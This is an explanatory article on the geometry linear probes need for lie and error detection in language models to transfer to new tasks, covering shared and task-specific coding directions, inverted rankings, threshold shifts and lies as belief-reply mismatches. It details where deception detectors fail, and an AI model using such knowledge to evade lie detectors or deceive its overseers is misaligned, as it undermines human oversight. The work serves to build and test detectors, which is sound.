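# The geometry a lie or error detector needs to work on unseen tasks

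## Probes for lies and errors, and the problem of new tasks

A lie or error detector for a language model estimates whether a piece of text is false, mistaken or dishonest. One common kind, the linear probe, is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Researchers fit it to labeled examples, such as a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones. A good probe classifies new examples of the same kind almost without error, but on a different task it may do no better than guessing, or may even rank the false statements above the true ones. Its performance on the new task depends on the geometric arrangement of the model's activity for the two tasks.

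### Activations and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and updates the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design that modern language models share, each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

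An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In Llama-3.3-70B, the main model that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) study in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, it has 8,192 entries, so each activation is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions and a set of statements gives a cloud of points. Neuroscientists treat the firing rates of a population of neurons in the same way, so *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews work on brains and artificial networks together.

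The axes of this space have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It therefore makes more sense to measure directions, distances and angles than to look for a single number that stores "truth".

### Fitting a probe

A linear probe consists of a direction $w$ and a threshold. It scores an activation $x$ by the projection $w \cdot x$ and labels it "true" if the score is above the threshold and "false" if it is below. In the picture of the cloud, the threshold is a flat boundary at right angles to $w$.

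The quickest way to get a direction is to subtract class means: average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and take $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. Logistic regression instead turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities of the correct labels are as high as possible across the training set. (With 8,192 dimensions and 1,200 examples, some direction will almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if somebody assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Success on the training examples themselves therefore means nothing.)

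Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose that, in two dimensions, true statements average $(1, 0)$ and false ones $(-1, 0)$, while an unrelated feature, perhaps sentence length, shifts every activation along the diagonal $(1, 1)$. The difference of means is horizontal, which is the direction in which truth moves the activations. If there is little other noise, logistic regression will settle near $(1, -1)$, because sentence length doesn't change the projection onto that direction. This direction classifies the dataset better, but it is about 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

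The same correction can be applied to the difference of means by multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Marks and Tegmark prove that for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds. They apply the correction only when the test examples come from the training dataset, and use the plain difference for every other dataset. That seems right, because the correction cancels the nuisance variation in the training data, and a new task may have other nuisance variation.

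### AUROC and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a probe with its threshold at 0 gives three true statements the scores 1, 2 and 3, and three false ones −1, −2 and −3. Accuracy and AUROC are both perfect. On a second task, every score is 5 points higher, so the true statements get 6, 7 and 8, the false ones get 4, 3 and 2, and the probe labels all six "true". Accuracy falls to 50%, but AUROC is still 1 because the direction still ranks every true statement above every false one. Only the threshold is wrong. If the order of the scores had also flipped, AUROC would be 0. The direction would still separate true statements from false ones perfectly,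 but with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign is easy with labels from the new task, but the error can't be noticed without them.

A probe with a high AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be useful. If 10 of 1,000 replies are lies, and a threshold catches 90% of the lies but also flags 10% of the honest replies, the probe raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

### Truth, correctness and lies

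Researchers train probes on at least three different targets, whose names are easy to confuse. One is whether a statement is factually true, regardless of who wrote it. For example, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false. Marks and Tegmark study only this target.

An error detector predicts whether the model's own answer is correct. For example, a model makes an error if it answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) studies this kind of detection with the aim of choosing among a model's answers.

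A lie is an assertion of something the model takes to be false. If the model answers "Canberra" when asked plainly for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when instructed to deceive, "Sydney" is a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a working label of this kind from the Liars' Bench dataset, under which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right.

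The same answer, "Sydney", is therefore an honest error from one model and a lie from another. A model that wrongly believed that Sydney was Australia's capital could even lie by saying "Canberra", although the Liars' Bench rule would not count that reply as a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define a narrower category, strategic deception, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model may say things it knows to be false without attempting this.

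### Linear structure in true and false statements

By 2023 several groups had trained truthfulness probes, and critics had found failures in them. Levinstein and Herrmann, for instance, showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Such a probe might have learned something that was only correlated with truth in its training data.

Marks and Tegmark responded with datasets so simple that the models' knowledge was hardly in doubt. Each dataset used one template on one topic: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", "x is larger than y". Other datasets negated these statements, replaced "larger" with "smaller", or joined two statements with "and" or "or". The models were the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

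They first looked for where the model might represent whether the statement was true. They ran the model on a short list of labelled statements ending in one about Chicago being in Canada, and replaced single activations with those from an otherwise identical run about Toronto to measure how much the relative probability of "TRUE" and "FALSE" shifted. Replacing activations over the end of the statement, including its full stop, had a marked effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they took the activations over the full stop at layer 15 and plotted them for each dataset along the two directions in which they varied most. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, even though the plotting method doesn't use labels.

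In both larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("larger" and "smaller" together) classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, regardless of the fitting method. The two datasets have almost nothing in common except that their statements are true or false.

Truth probes might instead be detecting plausibility, since true sentences also tend to be likely ones. Truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability the largest model gave the text in the plain Spanish set, but at −0.89 in the negated Spanish set, because the most likely way to finish a negated sentence is usually false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on datasets where likely text is often false. The truth probes must therefore have relied on something more than plausibility.

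They also added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements to see whether the model would then treat them as true. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (treated just like a true statement), the difference-of-means direction from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33, although the two probes classified about equally well. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test used plain Spanish statements, for which truth and likelihood nearly coincide, and the direction from the likely/unlikely text also scored 0.70.

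The directions separating true from false statements also did not always align. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they were the same. Within a single model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that truth competes with another feature, which might be a close association between words, such as "Beijing" and "China". This association correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. Training on statements together with their opposites cancels the correlation, and it improved transfer. They concede that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", and that they studied a single family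 of models.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later offered a reason why such structure would arise, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. Telling the two apart therefore helps the network predict what comes next. The network first memorises individual facts and only much later separates true from false along a line.

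Researchers disagree about how far the 2023 finding extends. Ying and colleagues list six papers that report truth directions generalizing very broadly and four that report failures or argue for several distinct notions of truth. Negation still causes errors. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that classify plain statements almost perfectly but, in some early layers, mislabel almost every negated one.

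### Why familiar data settles little

A lie or error detector is useful when nobody can check the model's output against the right answers, either because the question is too hard or because the answer depends on what the model itself believes. The probe must then be trained on a different task that has labels. The usual test holds back a fifth of that task's dataset and scores the probe on it, so it doesn't measure how well the probe works on the new task.

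*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on familiar and unfamiliar data. On familiar data, three reached an AUROC of 1.000, a logistic regression on the last token reached 0.996, and a difference of means on the last token came last with 0.948. The order of the last two reversed on two unfamiliar datasets pooled together, where the difference of means scored 0.696 and the logistic regression 0.571. The familiar data also gave no indication of how much results would differ between the two unfamiliar datasets. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one, and none scored above 0.706 on the other. The paper suggests this is because in the easier set, as in training, only the instructions distinguish honest from deceptive cases and the replies are identical, while in the harder set the difference is in what the replies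 say.

Probe scores need careful interpretation even on familiar data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning until we know how well the input text alone would predict the label. For example, if most statements ending in "China" were true, a probe could do well by detecting "China". Marks and Tegmark guarded against this by drawing the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones. For strategic deception, Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can label with confidence. Without such examples, researchers cannot build a test set for either familiar or new tasks.

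Neuroscientists had already studied a version of the transfer problem in the brain. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys whose task switched between two contexts without warning. They point out that with enough neurons and little noise, a linear decoder trained on examples of every condition can recover the context even if each condition sits at a random place in the space. If some conditions are left out of training, the decoder does no better than chance on them, because random placement gives it no common rule to extend. They therefore train on some conditions and test on the others, and say that a variable is in an *abstract format* when this works. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent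 neural networks*, studied two monkeys that performed the same task equally well. While the cue was on the screen, a decoder could read the current rule from the prefrontal neurons of either animal, but it worked on conditions outside its training in only one of them. A variable can therefore be readable in every condition without being readable by the same decoding rule in each. Likewise, when two probes on a language model are each nearly perfect on their own task, we still don't know whether any single probe would work on both.

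## The geometry that transfer requires

A probe trained on true and false statements about cities can be tested on true and false Spanish translations. Each of these four kinds of text has its own mean activation, and how well the probe works on the translations depends largely on where the four means lie relative to one another.

### Four arrangements

Bernardi and colleagues drew four arrangements of such points, using conditions from their monkey experiment and the firing rates of three neurons. The same pictures apply to a language model. The four points can be split into two pairs in three ways: true against false, cities against translations, and a mixed split that groups true city statements with false translations and false city statements with true translations.

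If the points lie at random places in a high-dimensional space, a linear readout trained on all four conditions can make any of the three splits, but one trained only on cities performs at chance on translations. Similarly, in one prefrontal area of Bernardi's monkeys, decoders for a time identified context with about 90% accuracy but performed at chance on new conditions.

The points might instead form two clusters, one containing both kinds of true statement and the other both kinds of false statement. A probe trained on cities then works on translations without any change. But a readout can recover only whether a statement is true, because nothing distinguishes a true city statement from a true translation.

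In a square, truth varies along one pair of sides and topic along the other. The step from "false" to "true" is the same for cities as for translations, so a truth probe transfers between topics, and a topic probe transfers between true and false statements. A linear readout cannot make the mixed split, which groups true city statements with false translations and false city statements with true translations, because the members of each group sit at opposite corners.

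Moving the corners of the square out of their common plane removes that limit. A linear readout can then make all three splits, and if the corners move only a moderate distance, truth and topic still transfer. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of distortions allows both the splits and the transfer. Testing a readout trained on all four conditions therefore can't distinguish the distorted square, where truth transfers, from random points, where it doesn't.

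### Splitting the means into parts

How large a distortion is too large? Let $y$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let $t$ be $+1$ for cities and $-1$ for translations. Measured from the center of the four points, the mean activation for each condition is

$$\mu(y,t) = t\,b + y\,g + y\,t\,s.$$

The vector $b$ is the task offset, which moves all city statements one way and all translations the other. The vector $g$ is the shared part of the truth code, which moves true statements in the same direction in both tasks. The vector $s$ is the task-specific part, which moves true statements in opposite directions in the two tasks. The coding direction, from the false mean to the true mean, is therefore $2(g+s)$ for cities and $2(g-s)$ for translations.

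Any four points fit this formula exactly, so using it requires no assumptions about the model. The simplifying assumptions are that $b$, $g$ and $s$ are at right angles and that the noise around each mean is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A right angle between $g$ and $s$ means that the two coding directions are equally long, which makes both tasks equally easy for their own probes.

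The clusters have only the vector $g$. The square has $b$ and $g$, and the distorted square also has a small $s$. For random points in many dimensions, all three vectors are about equally long.

For a readout trained on all four conditions, true and false statements are $2|g|$ apart, the two topics are $2|b|$ apart, and the two halves of the mixed split are $2|s|$ apart. If $s$ is large compared with the noise, it makes the mixed split readable and the two tasks' coding directions less aligned.

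### How well a probe transfers

Train a difference-of-means probe on cities, with enough examples to find the means precisely. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is

$$w = \frac{g+s}{\sqrt{|g|^2+|s|^2}}.$$

The separation is the distance between the average scores of true and false statements, in units of the noise. On cities it is $2\sqrt{|g|^2+|s|^2}$. To get the separation on translations, project their coding direction $2(g-s)$ onto $w$:

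$$d = \frac{2(g+s)\cdot(g-s)}{\sqrt{|g|^2+|s|^2}} = \frac{2\,(|g|^2-|s|^2)}{\sqrt{|g|^2+|s|^2}}.$$

The sign of $d$ depends only on which part is longer. If $g$ is longer than $s$, the probe ranks true translations above false ones. If $s$ is longer, it reverses that ranking, and if they are equally long, it does no better than chance.

The separation $d$ determines AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn true statement and a randomly drawn false one are scored in the right order. The difference between their scores has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, because both scores contribute noise. The chance that this difference is positive is therefore $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, apply this textbook formula to probes on new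 tasks. The formula requires only that scores be Gaussian within each class, and most of the scores in their data from three language models were roughly Gaussian.

In the following three cases, $|g|^2+|s|^2=5$, so a probe's AUROC on its own task is the same in all three. The last column is for a pooled probe, trained on equal numbers of true and false statements from both tasks. Its direction is $g$, because the task-specific parts cancel.

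| Length of g | Length of s | Cosine between coding directions | AUROC on own task | AUROC on other task | AUROC of pooled probe on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| √2.5 | √2.5 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.987 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The pooled column predicts transfer little better than the own-task column does, since it stays at 0.92 or above even when each task's own probe ranks the other task's examples almost perfectly backwards.

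When both tasks are equally easy, the separation on the new task is the separation on the old one multiplied by the cosine between the coding directions, which is given in the cosine column. A cosine of 0.6 reduces a separation of 4.5 to 2.7, which is still enough for an AUROC of 0.97. The same cosine would lower the AUROC of a weaker probe much more. If the separation on the training task were 2 (an AUROC of 0.92), the separation on the new task would be 1.2 (an AUROC of 0.80).

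Inversion seems to happen in practice too. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier trained on people's neural activity to tell whether their own position was on the left or right of a screen. When tested on the position of prey, its accuracy was 0.73 for the prey they had chosen but 0.32 for the prey they had not. With equal classes and equal Gaussian noise, a misplaced threshold can lower accuracy to 0.5 but not below, so 0.32 suggests a reversed direction, which is also the paper's interpretation. The truth probes that mislabeled almost every negated statement may be another example.

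Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, derived an equivalent criterion for neurons. Their monkeys chose between two gambles, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. The question was how well a decoder that had learned to tell high from low value on the left would work on the right. They described the four means as a rectangle with a random displacement at each corner. Rewritten in terms of $g$ and $s$, their formula for the error rate contains the same separation $d$. Its predictions nearly matched the errors of real decoders in all five brain regions they studied. (The displacements in their model are at right angles to one another, so it cannot produce an inverted code.)

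Johnston and colleagues also give a reason for a network to keep a task-specific part in its code. If the codes for value and side simply added up, a high offer on the left with a low one on the right would produce the same total activity as the reverse. Only a part that depends on the combination of value and side distinguishes the two cases. Too much of this part prevents transfer, but in their theory and in most of the regions they recorded, an intermediate amount allows low error both in transfer and in distinguishing the cases.

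### Why a good pooled probe may still fail

A natural response to poor transfer is to train one probe on many tasks. If it does well on all of them, it may seem to have found what they have in common.

Suppose five tasks have coding directions at right angles to each other, and each task's own probe reaches the same AUROC of 0.999 as before. A difference-of-means probe trained on all five tasks points along the sum of the five directions. Its cosine with each direction is $1/\sqrt{5}$, so the separation on each task falls from 4.47 to 2 and the AUROC falls to 0.92. A probe trained on only four of the tasks has an AUROC of 0.94 on each of them and 0.50 on the fifth.

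The pooled probe is the sum of five unrelated codes. The average of several coding directions at right angles to each other is never zero, so a set of tasks can seem to share a component that no further task has. The pooled score falls slowly as tasks are added, and would still be 0.84 with ten unrelated tasks.

Training on more tasks helps if the tasks have a part in common. Suppose they all share a part $g$ of length 1, and each also has its own part of length 2, at right angles to those of all other tasks. Averaging over $K$ tasks leaves $g$ intact and shrinks the task-specific part to length $2/\sqrt{K}$. A probe trained on one task scores 0.74 on a new one. A probe trained on four scores 0.98 on those and 0.84 on a new one, and as the number of training tasks grows, the score on new tasks approaches 0.92. With a code that has no shared part, a probe trained on four tasks still scores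 0.94 on those tasks but only 0.50 on a new one. The score on a new task is therefore a much better test of whether a code has a shared part than the scores on familiar tasks.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly, on seven sets of questions ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic. A probe trained on all seven performed nearly as well as the probes trained on single tasks. Performance fell substantially when they left the test task out of the training data, although probes transferred between similar sets, such as two collections of general-knowledge questions.

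They also added up the weights of the seven separate probes, and the sum did about as well as the jointly trained probe. This result doesn't establish that the directions are nearly at right angles, because if all seven probes pointed the same way, their sum would too, and it would work perfectly. Azizian and colleagues take the result as a sign of near-right angles on the grounds that overlapping directions would interfere when added. In a more informative test, they looked for the best combination of the six other probes, using labels from the target task to choose the weights. That combination still fell short of a probe trained on the target task, so much of the useful direction must lie outside the space that the other six span. The probes may still share part of that direction, but too little to match the task's own probe.

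Work on a more general version of the problem suggests that a detector may need more training tasks than there are task-specific features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) examines a training method meant to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment (here, every task). In the paper's linear model, if there are no more training environments than environment-specific features, the best solution by the method's own criterion still uses those features, so it will fail in some new environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proves that ordinary training on pooled data can do worse. In the cases it constructs, any linear classifier above a certain accuracy on all training environments is wrong at least half the time wherever the environment-specific feature is reversed. A language model need not resemble these worst cases, but they rule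 out any general guarantee that high accuracy on several tasks will carry over to the next.

The share of true statements in each task also matters. If 80% of the city statements were true but only 20% of the translations, the difference between the pooled means would be $2g + 1.2b$, and the probe would partly detect the topic. Using equal numbers of true and false statements within each task removes the $b$ term.

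### Why a correct ranking may still give wrong labels

The offset $b$ has not affected transfer so far because it was at right angles to the probe. If it is not at right angles, the square becomes a parallelogram. The truth edges are still parallel, so the ranking transfers perfectly, but moving from cities to translations shifts every score up or down by the same amount.

Suppose the separation is 4 on both tasks. On cities, false statements average $-2$ and true ones $+2$, and a threshold at 0 classifies 97.7% of each class correctly. If translations score 2 points higher, false ones average 0 and true ones average 4. Almost every true translation scores above the threshold, but so do half of the false ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, falls to 0.75, while AUROC stays at 0.998.

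If the ranking is sound, recentering the new data can repair the detector without labels. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) compares two ways of decoding elapsed time at one location after training at another. The errors of a fixed decoder grew when the directions for time and place were further from a right angle, and when more of the activity depended on particular combinations of time and place. The other decoder first moved the center of the new data to the center of the training data. Its errors depended only weakly on the angle, but still grew with the share of activity that depended on combinations. Recentering thus removes the effect of the offset $b$ and leaves the effect of the task-specific part $s$.

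Recentering a lie detector assumes that the new data contain lies and honest replies in the same proportion as the training data. With the same separation of 4, if lies average $+2$, honest replies average $-2$, and only 10% of the new replies are lies, the overall average is $-1.6$. Moving the threshold there would flag about 34% of the honest replies, even if the original threshold had been exactly right.

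Azizian and colleagues tested how thresholds transfer between real tasks by training a probe on six sets of questions and counting how often it accepted wrong answers as correct on a seventh. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. They then used conformal prediction, which uses further labeled examples to set a threshold that should keep the error rate below a chosen limit, here 30%. The average fell to 25%, but the rate in the worst fifth of cases was still at least 47%. A stricter version lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then recognized only 24% of correct answers.

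The offset alone doesn't explain these errors, because the probes also ranked answers less well on the task left out. The activations for most tasks formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot, which confirms that there are large offsets. But such a plot can't show how much of an offset lies along the probe's direction, and only that component moves the threshold.

### Unequal noise

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. The AUROC formula still works if the separation is measured against the noise along the probe:

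$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2}}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the coding direction of the new task at its full length, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations of the scores of true and false statements on that task. In the earlier case with $|g|=2$ and $|s|=1$, AUROC on the other task was 0.97. If the noise on that task had a standard deviation of 3 along $s$ instead of 1, AUROC would fall to 0.88, even with the same means.

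If only one class becomes noisier, classification at a fixed threshold may worsen more than the ranking. Suppose the mean scores of true and false statements are 4 apart, with the threshold halfway between them, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3 for false statements but stays at 1 for true ones. AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.90, and the share of false statements that pass as true rises from 2% to 25%.

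Noise in the training task also matters, because logistic regression and the noise-corrected difference of means both give less weight to noisy directions. Suppose that $|g|=2$ and $|s|=1$, as before, but the noise in both tasks has a standard deviation of 2 along $g$ and 1 in all other directions. On its own task, the noise-corrected probe scores 0.98 and the difference of means scores 0.96. On the other task, the corrected probe is at chance and the difference of means scores 0.85. The correction moved the probe toward $s$ because the task-specific part was less noisy.

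If the noise is instead concentrated along $s$, again with a standard deviation of 2, the correction improves the score on the other task from 0.93 to 0.995. Neither method is always safer. Transfer with a noise-corrected probe still depends on whether $g$ is larger than $s$, but each has to be measured relative to the noise in its own direction. If both tasks have the same noise covariance $\Sigma$, the condition becomes $g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g > s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s$.

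Noise also makes the angle between two trained probes hard to interpret. Suppose the true coding directions have a cosine of 0.6, and each probe is a difference of means from 600 true and 600 false statements in 8,192 equally noisy dimensions. Each probe has a small random error in every dimension, and together these errors form a vector longer than the coding direction. The cosine between the two probes will be only about 0.25, although each still scores about 0.89 on the other's task. The cosines below 0.5 that Azizian and colleagues report for most pairs are therefore weaker evidence of unrelated codes than they appear to be, and the study's failed transfers are better evidence.

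The Mahalanobis cosine, a covariance-weighted cosine, is a better guide. It weights each direction by how much the new task's activations vary along it, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on that task. In the example above it would be about 0.65. Ying and colleagues tested it on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC on new tasks in each of their eight combinations of model, layer and subject. A linear fit on the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The Mahalanobis cosine can't predict transfer to a task without labels, because one of the two probes has to be trained on that task. It also worked less well when that probe was a difference of means.

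More examples from the same task reduce a probe's random error but do not remove its task-specific error. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, found a comparable limit for difference-of-means readouts, although in their setting every task comes with its own labeled examples. Some of the error shrinks with more examples. The rest comes from overlap between the directions of different variables and from noise along those directions, and remains however many examples there are.

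### The conditions for transfer

For a probe's ranking to carry over to a new task, two things must hold:

- The new task's coding direction must have a positive projection on the probe, $w\cdot\delta>0$. For two equally easy tasks with equal noise in all directions, this means $|g|>|s|$.
- The projection must be large compared with the new task's noise along the probe. Parallel coding directions are not enough, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, because the test conditions may lie much closer together than the training conditions. With a separation of only 1, even a perfectly aligned probe scores 0.76. In that case a probe trained on the new task would do no better, so the problem is a weak signal, and comparing the two probes will show this.

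For the threshold to carry over as well, two more conditions apply:

- The midpoint between the two classes must stay close to the old threshold. The task offset must therefore have little component along the probe, or someone must correct for it.
- The spread of scores within each class must stay about the same. Otherwise the rates of false alarms and missed lies will change even if the midpoint does not.

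Unlabeled examples from the new task show whether the probe's scores have shifted overall, but not whether the cause is an offset or a different share of lies. Detecting an inverted ranking requires labels, but only a few. If the AUROC is either 0.97 or 0.03, five true and five false statements will almost always show which. Anyone who then reverses the probe's sign has used labels from the new task, so that task no longer counts as held out.

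## Choosing what to detect and which conditions to compare

The conditions for transfer all concern the coding direction, and the two classes it connects depend on what we want to detect. They are true and false statements for a truth probe, and honest replies and lies for a lie detector. Telling honest replies from lies involves both what the model believes and what it asserts.

### A lie as a mismatch

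Suppose a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and someone asks it either "Is Canberra the capital?" or "Is Sydney the capital?" Let $q$ be $+1$ if the model believes the correct answer is "yes" and $-1$ if "no". Let $a$ be $+1$ if it replies "yes" and $-1$ if "no".

| City in the question | Belief q | Reply a | Product qa | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +1 | "Yes" (+1) | +1 | Honest |
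| Canberra | +1 | "No" (−1) | −1 | Lie |
| Sydney | −1 | "Yes" (+1) | −1 | Lie |
| Sydney | −1 | "No" (−1) | +1 | Honest |

A reply is a lie when $q$ and $a$ have opposite signs, which is an exclusive-or because exactly one of the two is positive. Neither variable alone helps detect lies, since half of the "yes" replies and half of the "no" replies are lies.

Measured from their center, the four mean activations are

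$$\mu(q,a) = q\,u + a\,v + q\,a\,m,$$

where $u$ is the direction for belief, $v$ the direction for the reply, and $m$ the direction for whether the two match. In a purely factorized code, $m$ is zero. Honest replies then average $u+v$ or $-u-v$, and lies average $u-v$ or $v-u$. The overall mean of each class is zero, so every linear probe gives lies and honest replies the same average score. If the noise is also symmetric and the same in all four conditions, AUROC is exactly 0.5. (This is the mixed split that a linear readout cannot make on a square.)

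A threshold can still reach 75% accuracy on the exclusive-or by cutting off one corner of the square, which labels three of the four conditions correctly. In the discussion under the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one commenter describes probes that read each of two features with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. A model with no direction for the exclusive-or could have given the same result.

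If $m$ is not zero, a probe along it separates honest replies from lies by $2|m|$. With a noise level of 1, $|m| = 1$ is enough for an AUROC of 0.92. For such a probe to work on a new task, the part of $m$ that all tasks share must outweigh the part that changes from task to task. Having one direction for belief and one for reply that stay the same across tasks does not guarantee this.

This problem can go unnoticed if the model replies "yes" to everything in the dataset. The lies are then the cases where $q=-1$, and a difference-of-means probe finds the direction $u+m$. On "no" replies, the step from lies to honest replies is $2(m-u)$, so if $u$ and $m$ are at right angles, the probe works only if $m$ is longer than $u$. With $|u|=2$ and $|m|=1$, the probe's AUROC is 0.999 on "yes" replies and 0.03 on "no" replies. A test therefore needs both lies that deny something true and lies that assert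 something false.

Results from small networks suggest that networks can form a direction like $m$. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to report, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both were on. Every neuron contributed to every output, and a different weighting of the same neurons can give any other logical function of two inputs, including the exclusive-or. But with the idealized neuron responses that Newgas lists, reading the exclusive-or takes weights at least twice as large as reading a single input. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so if belief and mismatch both fit the training labels, the probe will tend to rely on belief.

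The post reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read exclusive-ors of features that the model had no apparent use for. One commenter suggests that these are a by-product, because a network computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Another expects them to be weaker than the basic features. A direction that arose by accident would have little reason to stay the same across tasks, but a model that keeps track of whether its own reply is false might have a more stable direction for it.

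The alternative is to read the model's belief and assertion separately and compare them. The assertion is usually easy to read because it is in the text. If the belief readout is right 90% of the time, the assertion readout is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the comparison is right 89% of the time, because it is right when both readouts are right or both are wrong. This method needs no lies for training, but the belief readout has to keep working while the model lies, which can't be tested on honest examples. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reads knowledge separately. It borrows the Concealed Information Test from forensic psychology and contrasts the correct option with wrong alternatives.

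### Errors that leave no trace

If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, its assertion matches its belief. If its activations have the same distribution during such mistakes as during correct answers, no detector that reads those activations can tell the mistakes from the correct answers, whatever the geometry. Smith and colleagues, for example, would not expect a detector to notice when a model is wrong about an event because of its knowledge cutoff.

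*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that this problem is common. It finds that hidden states encode whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. Detectors work well when a false answer has little connection to the input, but poorly when it comes from the same recall process as a correct answer. Errors that come from this recall process are more frequent on popular topics.

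Errors that look exactly like correct answers limit the score a probe can reach. If they make up 40% of a model's errors, and the probe ranks the other 60% perfectly, its AUROC is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$. Imperfect transfer could give the same score, but then a probe trained on the new task would do better.

### A grid of eight conditions

For truth, a useful minimum is to compare every combination of three variables: whether the statement is true, whether it contains a negation, and which task it belongs to. The sentences below come from the training data in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026).

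| Task | Form | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Plain | The city of Krasnodar is in Russia. | The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa. |
| Cities | Negated | The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa. | The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia. |
| Translations | Plain | The Spanish word "isla" means "island". | The Spanish word "pie" means "lake". |
| Translations | Negated | The Spanish word "pie" does not mean "lake". | The Spanish word "isla" does not mean "island". |

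The grid includes negated statements because negation separates truth from the association between words such as "Krasnodar" and "Russia". A probe that detected only association would classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

All eight conditions are needed because a probe can work when either the negation or the task changes and still fail when both change. Let $n$ be $+1$ for plain and $-1$ for negated statements, and $t$ be $+1$ for cities and $-1$ for translations. Suppose the coding direction for truth is $2(g + n\,s_n + t\,s_t)$, where $g$ is the shared part, $s_n$ changes sign with negation, and $s_t$ changes sign with the task. Suppose also that the three are at right angles, with lengths 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and that the noise level is 1. A probe trained on plain city statements then has an AUROC of 0.97 on both negated city statements and plain translations,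 but only 0.40 on negated translations.

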